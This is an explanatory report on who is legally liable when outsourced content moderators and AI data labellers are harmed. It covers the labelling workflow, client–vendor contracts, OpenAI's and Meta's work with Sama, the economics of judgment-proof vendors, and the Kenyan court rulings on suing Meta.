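# Legal liability for harm to outsourced content moderators and AI data workers

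## The work, the workers and the legal questions

Social media companies and AI developers need people to review and sort violent, sexual and hateful material. Content moderators decide whether a post may stay on a platform such as Facebook or TikTok. Other workers label the text and images from which AI models learn to recognise such material. The term "data workers" covers both groups here. Platforms employed their own moderators in the early years of social media, but as they expanded into hundreds of markets they began to outsource the work to firms, many of which hire where wages are low.

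The firm that hires the worker is usually not the firm that wants the work done. When the work makes someone ill, or the jobs disappear, people in several countries dispute which firm should be liable for the harm. The question was still unsettled in Nairobi in November 2026, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on moderators who say that the job damaged their mental health.

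### From a violent post to a label

Coda Story (2023) profiled a moderator it calls Wabe, an Ethiopian who worked in Nairobi for Sama, a San Francisco company that then supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. He went through hundreds of posts in an eight-hour shift and had between 60 and 70 seconds to decide whether each one broke Facebook's rules. In January 2022 the moderation system flagged a livestream from the civil war in Ethiopia and sent it to him. It showed the killing of dozens of people, and he recognised some of them as friends from home.

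When a user reports a post or software detects it, the post enters a queue. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, compares the queue to an assembly line because the moderator has to finish one item before moving to the next. The moderator checks the post against the company's rulebook and decides whether the platform removes it or leaves it up. Software measures the moderator's speed and accuracy, and a poor score can lead to a warning or the loss of the job.

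Moderators' decisions can also become training data. A post paired with a moderator's decision is a labelled example, and a company with millions of them can train a model to make the same decisions. Meta's own model learns from past decisions by human moderators, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on Meta's plan to automate most of its moderation.

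In AI data work, the developer supplies the text. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that does not produce graphic descriptions of violence. It collects thousands of passages, from the web or from a model's own output, and sends them in batches to an outsourcing firm, as OpenAI did with Sama. The developer also sends written definitions of each category. A worker reads a passage in which a man stabs a neighbour, labels it "violence" and may also grade how graphic it is. A second worker or a quality auditor may check the label. The firm then returns the batch.

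The developer now splits the labelled passages into two parts and uses the larger part to train a classifier, a program that gives each passage a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the passage is violent. Let *y* be 1 if the worker marked the passage violent and 0 if not. A common measure of the classifier's error on that passage is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

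If the worker marked the passage violent, the loss is about 0.11 when the classifier gives it 0.9 and about 2.3 when the classifier gives it 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. The developer defines what counts as violence, but in this kind of training those definitions affect the classifier only through the labels.

The developer uses the smaller part of the passages to test the classifier. Suppose this part holds 1,000 passages, of which workers labeled 100 as violent, and the classifier flags 90, of which 80 have the "violent" label. It has then caught 80% of the violent passages (its recall), and 89% of its flags were right (its precision). Both calculations use the workers' labels as the correct answers, so errors in the labels can distort the test as well as the training. A developer who is satisfied with the result can use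 the classifier as a safety filter, either to block requests to a chatbot or its answers, or to remove violent passages from the data for the next model.

### Three kinds of work

Live moderators judge posts that people have just published, and their decisions take effect at once, while data labellers work on stored material to produce a dataset. Once a model can write, workers also rate its answers. The rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better or safer one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The chatbot itself learns to refuse dangerous requests, which also counts as a safety filter in the sense used here. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation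 that studies multinational companies, adds that workers increasingly test chatbots after release, for example to check that the chatbots give no instructions for violence or self-harm.

These differences could matter in court. No one can fully predict what a moderator on a live queue will see next. But a developer who assembles a batch of passages about child abuse knows in advance what the workers will read, and would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

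Job titles are a poor guide to the work. James Oyange, a former moderator in Nairobi, thought he had taken a customer service job at a call centre and learned what the work was only after he started (Cockerell, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, 2025). Definitions vary too. Yang's *An AI job boom?* (2026) counts moderating among the tasks of data work, alongside categorising, labelling and testing, while DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) limits the term to small standardised tasks that people do through online platforms.

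### Clients, vendors and freelancers

The usual arrangement involves a client, a vendor and workers. The client, such as Meta or OpenAI, buys the work and uses the result. The vendor, such as Sama, Majorel or Telus, contracts with the client and hires the workers, who have no contract with the client. Sometimes the vendor passes part of the work to a subcontractor. At consultations for GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), African participants complained that these layers of contracting made it hard for workers to find out who was responsible for their wages, grievances or mental health.

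Vendors generally bring workers together in an office, under team leaders and quality auditors, often on short contracts. The client still writes the rules on content, and the tools that workers use can change with its specifications. Much of the litigation depends on how much of this control the client keeps and whether keeping it makes the client liable.

In the freelance model, a website replaces the vendor. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* describes the process on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen. The worker opens an account, sometimes passes a qualification test, and looks for tasks. The client checks the finished work, and if it approves, the platform pays the worker and keeps a fee. Platforms class these workers as independent contractors, so in many countries minimum wage and social security rules do not cover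 them. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, told AFP (2025) that she worked for five platforms, earning 5 to 25 US cents a task. In March 2024 the labelling platform Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries, as a former worker documented for the Data Workers' Inquiry. The account holders lost their income without being formally dismissed.

Some companies still employ moderators directly. Of the 19 US moderators in one part of *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, 42% worked for a major technology company rather than a vendor. That sample is too small to represent the industry, and more than half of the group earned at least $90,000 a year. By contrast, Sama told Coda Story that its moderators in Kenya made between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax.

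### How many people do this work

Nobody knows how many people do this work. A commonly cited estimate by Sarah Roberts, a scholar of the industry, is that vendors employ about 100,000 moderators worldwide, as Coda Story reported in 2023. At that time, Meta said more than 15,000 people reviewed its content, but it did not say how many were its own employees.

Both numbers are probably out of date, because Meta has been replacing reviewers with AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on vendors and give AI systems work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would still make the riskiest decisions. By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers this year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Human review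 of some types of content may fall by more than 90%.

The broadest recent estimate of data work on platforms is the World Bank's figure of 156.4 million "microworkers", based on a 2022 survey. This is far too high as a count of people who label data for AI, because the World Bank's list of microtasks includes solving captchas, liking social media posts and filling in questionnaires, as well as content moderation and data annotation. Most microworkers work fewer than ten hours a week.

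The estimate also depends on the method. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* surveyed internet users in 17 countries and extrapolated to the rest of the world from 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from online gig workers. This gave an estimate of about 435 million online gig workers, 36% of them microworkers. A second method, which counted registered accounts on platforms and corrected for people with several accounts, gave 154 million gig workers in total, fewer than the survey's microworkers alone. Registered users are not necessarily active, and an earlier study by Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany put the active share at 8.6%. The World Bank concedes that there are "no reliable data sources" on the size of online gig work.

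Market estimates are no better a guide to the size of the workforce. Oxford Economics (2025), in a study hosted by the vendor Scale AI, put the US market for data annotation in 2024 at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion. The safest reading is that there were around 100,000 outsourced moderators before the recent cuts, and that a much larger but uncounted group labels data. Much of that labeling is part-time, and most of it does not involve violent material.

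### The legal terms

The terms below recur in the litigation. Their details differ from country to country, and the examples are simplified.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract of service | A contract that makes a person an employee, as opposed to an independent business selling a service | A moderator works fixed shifts for a wage under a vendor's supervisors. |
| Negligence and duty of care | A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone; negligence is a breach of that duty that causes harm | A vendor knows that its moderators are in distress, offers no help, and one of them develops a disorder as a result. |
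| Vicarious liability | An employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work | A supervisor carelessly keeps a moderator in shock at the screen, and the vendor has to pay for the harm. |
| No-fault injury scheme | A statutory system that compensates injury at work without proof of negligence | A moderator shows that the job caused the illness and receives a sum under a fixed formula. |
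| Exclusivity bar | A rule that a worker covered by a no-fault scheme cannot also sue the employer for negligence | The same moderator sues the vendor for a larger sum, and the court dismisses the claim. |
| Jurisdiction | A court's power to decide a case against a particular defendant | A Nairobi judge has to decide whether an American client must defend itself in Kenya. |
| Interim order | A temporary order that holds until the court decides the case | A judge forbids a vendor to dismiss its moderators before the trial. |
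| Final judgment | The decision that settles the claim in that court, subject to any appeal | After a trial, the judge finds the vendor negligent and awards damages. |

Workers who win an interim order have not won the dispute, because such an order often requires only an arguable case. A worker who persuades a court that the client was the real employer gains an employee's rights against the client, but may lose the right to sue it for negligence because of the exclusivity bar.

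### The four questions

A worker with a claim must first decide whom to sue. The vendor is the obvious defendant because it signed the contract, but the client may have more money and more influence over the work. The client is seldom vicariously liable, because vicarious liability generally does not cover the wrongs of independent contractors. The worker therefore has to establish liability on another basis, such as by showing that the client was in fact an employer or was negligent in the part of the work it controlled. Many claimants sue both companies. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union brought a case against Telus and Meta together after Telus cut 2,062 moderation jobs in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. Workers may also struggle to get basic documents. Okinyi and Oyange (2026)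 describe using European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had never received.

The worker must also choose where to sue. A court in the worker's country is close to the witnesses and knows the local labour law, but it may lack jurisdiction over a foreign client, or power over the client's assets. A court in the client's home country has that power but may decide that the case belongs elsewhere. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company in Kenya for 3.6 billion shillings.

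The claimant must also identify a duty that the defendant broke. AFP reports that Kenya, like many other countries, has no law specific to data annotation, so lawyers rely on general rules on dismissal, pay, discrimination and safety at work. Several such claims can arise from one workplace. In Barcelona, the union calls the redundancies retaliation, and more than half of the dismissed workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

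The remaining difficulty is proving harm. A payslip and a dismissal letter do much to prove a lost job, but a worker claiming psychological injury normally needs a diagnosis and evidence that this job caused it. Studies find high rates of distress among moderators, but these rates do not show what made a particular person ill. Wabe had survived torture and prison in Ethiopia before he saw the livestream, and a defendant could argue that this history was the real cause. A freelancer with accounts on five platforms would also have to show whose material caused the harm.

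## How contracts divide money, control and risk

Workers seldom see the contract between client and vendor, but it shapes what content they see, how fast they must judge it and how much money the vendor can spend on looking after them. It can also determine which company pays if a worker becomes ill.

### Why clients use vendors

A 2007 settlement with New York's attorney general required Facebook to remove pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user's report. Its own staff could not keep up, so it turned to outsourcing. According to the Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation, managers hoped for lower costs, tax and regulatory benefits, and a workforce they could quickly expand or shrink in places where Facebook had no office or language skills. Accenture, the consulting firm that became Facebook's largest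 moderation vendor, supplied about 300 workers in 2015 and about 3,000 in 2016.

Vendors also offer experience in running this kind of workplace. Majorel told Coda Story that its moderators could get psychological support at any hour, and that a safe workplace was essential to good service. Nairobi's vendors recruit from across Africa, which gives clients languages they would otherwise lack. Kauna Malgwi, who had come from Nigeria to study psychology, reviewed posts in Hausa for Sama.

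Sama hired 500 people from Kibera, one of Africa's largest slums. Grace Mutung'u, a digital rights researcher, recalled new recruits who thought they had escaped the hard manual work their parents did. Sama was a pioneer of what the industry calls impact sourcing. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), based on fieldwork at three of Sama's East African centres, defines this as employing disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty and create secure jobs.

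These benefits are real, but most come from hiring people in Nairobi, which a client could do directly. A vendor adds management experience and lets the client cut the workforce without dismissing anyone itself, a flexibility that is valuable to the client because someone else bears the insecurity.

### Price and targets

A contract can set a price per hour or per item. If the client pays by the hour, slow work costs it more, so it has a reason to ask for output targets. If the client pays by the item, the vendor loses money whenever an item takes longer than expected, and may hurry its workers to recover the loss. In both cases, breaks and counselling reduce the vendor's profit unless the client pays for them separately.

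Foxglove, a British legal organisation that supports moderators' lawsuits, drew on the New York Times investigation to estimate that Accenture received about $50 for each hour of moderation and paid the moderator about $18. The remaining $32 had to cover offices, managers and recruitment as well as any profit.

Accuracy targets give the client a more consistent product, but they put workers' jobs at risk. Accenture employees said that moderators could be fired if they misapplied Facebook's policies more than 5% of the time. Newton reported for the technology site The Verge that moderators at Cognizant, another of Facebook's vendors, could be fired for a handful of mistakes a week.

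Some of those mistakes may be due to chance in the sampling. In a hypothetical audit of 50 decisions with a 5% error limit, a moderator whose true error rate is 4% would have about a one in three chance of making at least three errors in the sample and failing. Changes to the rules add to the problem. Fifteen current and former employees told the New York Times that Facebook revised its content policies so often that Accenture had trouble keeping up.

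### Software and rules

In 2012 Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train Accenture's workers to use Facebook's software and follow its guidelines on which posts to delete, keep or escalate. This kind of arrangement gives the client detailed control over the decisions of a contractor's workers, but a court may treat that control as evidence that the client is their employer.

The contract also gives the client control over much of the hazard. The client decides which posts go to human reviewers and whether its software blurs images or shows them in full. The vendor decides when workers take breaks and whether they can see a counsellor. Either company can make the work safer, and if neither does, each can point to precautions the other could have taken.

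Information about harm may also fail to reach the company that writes the rules. Joshua Sklar, a former Accenture moderator in Austin, said that workers who took a content problem directly to Facebook risked a reprimand, and that Facebook learned about problems more slowly as a result. Facebook said that anyone filtering content could raise concerns.

### Secrecy about clients

Confidentiality clauses can bind both the vendor and its workers. Experts told the news site Rest of World that contracts often limit what vendors may say, which helps technology companies distance themselves from the workforce. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals big tech's secretive outsourcing practices exploiting African workers* (2025) reproduces part of that article. Malgwi told Coda Story that she signed an agreement threatening legal consequences if she told anyone she reviewed Facebook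 content.

Some confidentiality is reasonable. Moderators may see private information about users, and people who know the exact rules can write posts that evade them. But neither concern is a reason to make workers conceal the client's name.

This secrecy makes it harder for a worker with a claim to show what the client did. Malgwi later asked both companies for the personal data they held on her. Sama sent some payslips and part of the confidentiality agreement, but by her account it did not disclose that it had shared her data with Meta. She found that out when Facebook answered her separate request.

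### Codes of conduct, audits and indemnities

A client can require a vendor to meet minimum standards, often by attaching a code of conduct to the contract, and can reserve the right to audit the vendor's records and premises. Meta has said that it requires "industry-leading conditions" from its partners, according to the article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. That phrase doesn't set a maximum number of hours of exposure or a minimum amount of counselling that an auditor could check, though Meta's contracts may be more specific.

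Even a precise standard can fail to measure whether support helps moderators. In 2018 Accenture introduced a policy called WeCare, under which its mental health counsellors became "wellness coaches". Counsellors said the policy limited their ability to treat people because Accenture told them not to make psychological assessments or diagnoses, and to offer short-term support such as walks or calming music. An auditor who counted support staff would still have found them in place. An auditor at Majorel's Nairobi office would also have found therapists, but a TikTok moderator there, whom Coda Story calls Johanna, stopped going to individual sessions after her manager raised something she had told her therapist in confidence.

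Codes of conduct are also hard to enforce. A code is usually the vendor's promise to the client, so in many legal systems workers cannot sue the vendor for breaking it. The client can demand improvements or end the contract, but workers may lose their jobs if the contract ends. Inspecting closely and ordering changes could also strengthen the argument that the client controlled the workplace, so its lawyers may prefer a general promise from the vendor over detailed supervision.

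Under an indemnity, the vendor has to reimburse the client if an injured moderator sues the client and wins. The client can then keep control of the rules while the vendor bears the financial risk, but the indemnity protects the client only as far as the vendor can pay.

### The right to leave

Outsourcing contracts often let the client leave on notice without giving a reason. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract with Sama, which then announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work, and one of its managers described such changes as standard in the industry. The possibility that a client will leave affects its relationship with the contractor long before it does so.

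The threat is strongest when the vendor depends on the client more than the client depends on it. Facebook had hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms for moderation since 2012, while the vendor TaskUs got about a third of its business from Facebook. A vendor in that position may accept a low price or a difficult target without objecting. Even a large vendor can lose a client quickly. Days after Meta invested billions in Scale AI, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI was already relying on it less.

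Workers bear much of this risk even when their employer survives. Some Accenture staff who lost their places on Facebook's contract said the firm offered "no guarantee" of other work, according to Entrepreneur's *Facebook Contract Workers Were Reportedly Let Go in a Zoom Call*.

Vendors can also withdraw. Cognizant gave up content moderation in 2019, after The Verge's reporting, and expected to lose at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs. Accenture's chief executive also ordered a review of the Facebook work, and executives argued over the psychological toll and the damage to the firm's reputation. Accenture kept the contracts, and former executives said this was because the client was too valuable to lose.

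### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-documented example in AI data work is smaller. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI used their labels to build a toxic-text detector and later added it to ChatGPT.

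OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

The $12.50 price was six to nine times the take-home wage, but this ratio overstates Sama's margin because it compares a price before costs with a wage after tax. Sama said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. It said the top wage was $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid close to that.

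Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours, a shift cost it $112.50, or about $1.60 per passage at 70 passages and 45 cents at 250. Workers would have had nearly eight minutes for each passage at Sama's figure, but just over two minutes at 250. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words, which most people could not read in two minutes, so workers could have kept that pace only if most passages were short.

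OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. But OpenAI supplied the text and defined the work. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through, and the document Perrigo saw records no answer.

All four workers described lasting psychological effects. They said that counselling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to produce more, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure, which suggests that it had relied on Sama's assurances. Four accounts cannot establish what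 three dozen workers experienced, but they show that a right to counselling can be of little use to workers under pressure to keep working.

The relationship ended over a different project. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot and cancelled its other contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and could not confirm what the files showed because it had not opened them.

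Four workers said their managers gave another reason for the cancellation, which was TIME's 14 February investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. The two explanations are compatible, and the timing does not show which mattered more.

Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI put the contracts' final value at about $150,000. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up more than a quarter of a junior labeller's basic salary and bonus combined. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Perrigo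 does not report which company had agreed to pay if a worker sued for injury.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a worker in such a project did sue the vendor and won. The vendor might not have enough money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what this possibility does to a company's behaviour before anyone is hurt. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for everyone, counting both the company and the victim, minimises

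*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

This means spending on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. But a company with assets *y*, less than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it is liable for every accident and cares only about average costs, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It then takes too little care, or none if *y* is low enough.

In a hypothetical example, a prevention programme, such as shorter shifts and early treatment, costs a vendor $800 a worker and cuts each worker's chance of psychological injury from 20% to 10%. If a court would award $15,000 for each injury, the programme reduces expected damages from $3,000 to $1,500 a worker. A vendor that can pay the damages in full would buy the programme because it saves $1,500 for $800. If the vendor can pay only $5,000 for each injury, its expected loss falls from $1,000 to $500 a worker, so it would not spend $800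 on the programme.

The poorer vendor also has an advantage in bidding for contracts. Its expected cost of injuries is $1,000 a worker, while the solvent vendor has to cover $800 for prevention and $1,500 for the remaining risk, or $2,300 in total. If the two are otherwise identical, the poorer vendor can underbid its rival by up to $1,300 a worker, and a client that chooses on price will tend to pick the company least able to compensate injured workers. Shavell similarly argues that judgment-proof companies take on too much dangerous work because their victims bear part of the cost.

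The vendor has even less financial reason to prevent injuries when many workers are injured at once. Suppose it has 100 workers and $100,000 in total assets. The prevention programme would cut expected injuries from about 20 to 10, and damages from $300,000 to $150,000. Either sum would bankrupt the vendor, so the programme would save it nothing in damages.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the example under different rules, again with a single worker. Savings are reductions in expected payments, before subtracting the $800 cost of prevention. The company is liable for every injury unless a row mentions negligence.

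| Situation | Vendor saves | Client saves | Who pays for prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor liable, can pay $15,000 | $1,500 | $0 | Vendor |
| Vendor liable, can pay $5,000 | $500 | $0 | Nobody |
| Vendor liable only if negligent, can pay $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 | Vendor |
| Client liable, no indemnity | $0 | $1,500 | Client |
| Client liable, indemnity from a vendor that can pay $5,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Client |
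| Client liable, indemnity from a vendor that can pay $7,500 | $750 | $750 | Nobody, unless they share the cost |
| Vendor must insure in full, insurer can check prevention | $1,500 | $0 | Vendor |
| Vendor must insure in full, insurer cannot check prevention | $0 | $0 | Nobody |

Negligence changes the result, even though the vendor is no richer than before, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule even if a worker is injured. If courts treat the programme as proper care, buying it removes the vendor's whole expected payment of $1,000. Shavell finds more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, which makes a company pay for every accident it causes. The advantage depends on courts being able to tell good care from bad. If a judge decided that providing a wellness coach with no power to diagnose anyone was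 proper care, the vendor could escape liability by spending much less than $800.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, disputes the comparison. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but does not use up the assets available for damages. The paper finds that when care costs money, companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence. In the example, a vendor that spends $800 of its $5,000 on prevention has only $4,200 left to lose, so the injured worker in effect bears part of the cost. This makes prevention slightly more attractive under strict liability, but the vendor's total expected cost is still $1,220 with the programme and $1,000 without it, so it buys the programme only under the negligence rule.

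Making the client liable has a greater effect, because a company such as Meta or OpenAI can pay damages in full. The client could fund the programme by paying the contractor a higher price. Spread over a 2,000-hour working year, $800 is 40 cents an hour, or about 3% of the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama. The client could also use its own software to reduce workers' exposure to harmful material.

An indemnity has a limited effect on this result because the vendor may be unable to pay. If both companies could always pay, it would matter little which one the law made liable, since their contract could move the cost to the other. But a vendor with $5,000 can cover only a third of the damages, so the client remains exposed to the other $10,000 and still has reason to pay for prevention. If the vendor has $7,500, however, prevention saves each company $750, so neither will spend $800 on it alone,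 although together they would save $1,500. They could solve this by splitting the cost in the contract, provided that each knows what the other stands to lose.

Insurance could pay the damages that a judgment-proof vendor can't, but the vendor has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might owe $100,000, so 70 per cent of the premium for full cover would pay for damages that the person could never have paid anyway. For the vendor with $5,000, full cover at a fair price would cost $1,500 even with the prevention programme in place, which is more than the $1,000 it expects to lose with no insurance and no programme.

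A legal requirement to insure would remove that choice. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it. The requirement may also shut out some companies with few assets, which in this industry could include small local employers. An insurer could check a moderator's hours of exposure from the client's software logs, if the client shared them, but would find it much harder to check how supervisors behave. Premiums are therefore unlikely to reflect conduct like that of Wabe's supervisor, who refused his request for a five-minute break after the livestream from Ethiopia.

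A vendor's incentive to prevent harm depends as much on the chance of a successful claim as on its ability to pay. Accenture is a large multinational and was hardly judgment-proof, yet its counsellors complained about the limits on their work. If only one injured worker in three can obtain damages, because the others cannot prove the cause or find a court with jurisdiction, the solvent vendor's saving from the programme also falls from $1,500 to $500, and it refuses the programme as the poor vendor does. Requiring vendors to hold more money would not help those workers unless the law also made their claims easier to bring.

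Reputation can make up for some of this. The vendor with $5,000 would buy prevention if each injury also cost it more than $3,000 in lost business. Vendors do lose customers over bad publicity. After TIME's report on the Facebook work, zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary, ended its business with Sama. But Cognizant in 2019 and Sama in 2022 dropped work after critical press reports. This protected staff from the material, but some of them lost their income. Confidentiality clauses also make bad publicity less likely, because they make it harder to connect the harm to a company's name.

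By late 2026 it was unclear whether Sama could pay former moderators' claims. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that Sama told creditors in a letter that it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama cited lawsuits, but the loss of its major Meta contract seven months earlier may also have contributed. In a liquidation, people with unpaid claims generally compete with other creditors for whatever is left, so former moderators now have a stronger reason to seek payment from Meta.

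## Suing a foreign client in Kenya

Meta Platforms, Inc. is based in California, and its subsidiary Meta Platforms Ireland is based in Dublin. Both deny having any presence in Kenya, and neither signed a contract with the moderators in Nairobi. Former moderators sued both companies in a Kenyan court. The dispute over whether they could sue there lasted until September 2024 and delayed any trial of their claims against Meta.

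### The two petitions

Daniel Motaung, a South African, signed a contract with Sama's Kenyan company in February 2019 to moderate content in Nairobi for 60,000 shillings a month. The contract made disputes subject to Kenyan law and Kenyan courts, as Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court recorded in *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). In May 2022 he sued Sama and two Meta companies in that court on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators, alleging poor working conditions and unfair labour practices. Nothias (2026) adds that he also alleged human trafficking and union busting.

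Motaung filed a constitutional petition, which alleges a breach of rights in Kenya's constitution, such as the right to fair labour practices. The rules for these petitions let a claimant name anyone who allegedly violated those rights, so Motaung could name Meta without having a contract with it.

The other petition concerns mass dismissal. In January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators that Meta was not renewing its contract and that they would lose their jobs. On 20 March, 43 of them, led by Kiana Monique Arendse, sued Sama, both Meta companies, and Majorel, the vendor taking over the work. According to Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), they alleged that the redundancy of 260 moderators was a sham and a reprisal for Motaung's petition. They also claimed that Majorel had agreed not to hire anyone who had worked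 through Sama.

*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a case separate from both petitions. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group, brought the case, alleging that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war. Their claim concerns the people the posts targeted, not the workers who reviewed them. Nothias mistakenly heads his account of this case with the name of the Arendse case.

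### Why reports count 183 to 187 petitioners

More moderators joined Arendse's petition in April 2023, and reports have since disagreed about the total. Much of the confusion probably comes from the case titles, because the respondents in an appeal by Meta include all the opposing parties, some of which are companies.

| Number | Who uses it | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The title of a June 2023 ruling | The moderators who filed the petition in March 2023 |
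| 183 | The April 2023 ruling, Nothias | The full list of petitioners after others joined |
| 184 | The 2024 appeal judgment, in places | Moderators numbered as respondents 3 to 186 |
| 185 | ABC News, Muthoni | Possibly the same 184 plus Motaung |
| 186 | NTV Kenya | The words "Motaung & 186 others" in the appeal's title |
| 187 | TechCabal | Every respondent in that title, including Motaung and Sama |

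The official list of 183 petitioners repeats one name, as the 10th and the 68th petitioner, so it contains at most 182 different names. The April ruling puts the number of "other" petitioners who joined the original 43 at 183, and the appeal judgment puts it at 133, but subtracting 43 from the 183 on the list gives 140. The best figure for Arendse's petition is 183 listed petitioners, with Motaung's petition counted separately.

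### Serving papers on a company abroad

A court normally gains jurisdiction, or legal power, over a defendant when the claimant delivers the court papers to it, a step called service. If the defendant is a foreign company with no presence in Kenya, the claimant must first ask the court for permission, known as leave, to serve it abroad. The judge decides whether the case justifies this, and the court has jurisdiction over the company only after service. The company can then appear "under protest", which means it comes to court only to dispute that jurisdiction.

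Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules allow service abroad on several grounds, including that the foreign defendant is a "necessary or proper party" to a suit against someone the claimant has already served in Kenya. Meta hired its moderators through a company in Nairobi, which kept Meta's name off their employment contracts. The moderators could serve that company in Kenya and use this ground to try to join Meta to the case.

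Motaung did not ask for leave at first. He argued that he did not need it because Meta already did business in Kenya, where it offered Facebook and WhatsApp, sold advertising and paid taxes. A Nairobi law firm had answered his letter of demand on Meta's behalf, so he served the petition on that firm. A different firm then appeared for Meta under protest and asked Justice Jacob Gakeri to dismiss the claims against the company.

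On 6 February 2023 Gakeri agreed with Meta about service. Foreign companies have to register before they carry on business in Kenya, and he held that Motaung had to prove that Meta was carrying on business there. Motaung had not shown that Meta had a registered office, and most of his documents were unauthenticated printouts from the internet. Gakeri was "not satisfied" that the court had jurisdiction over Meta.

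The judge nevertheless refused to dismiss the claims and gave Motaung the chance to apply for leave. Motaung said that Meta had assigned and supervised his work, and only evidence could show whether this was true. Dismissal would have left that question unanswered because of a procedural defect, and a payment of legal costs could compensate Meta for having to stay in the case.

After this ruling, Meta remained a named party, but the court did not yet have power over the company. Several accounts make the ruling sound like a clearer defeat for Meta. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says in its timeline that the court ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Nothias writes that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped to convince the judge, but the passage he quotes is Motaung's argument, which the judge found unproved.

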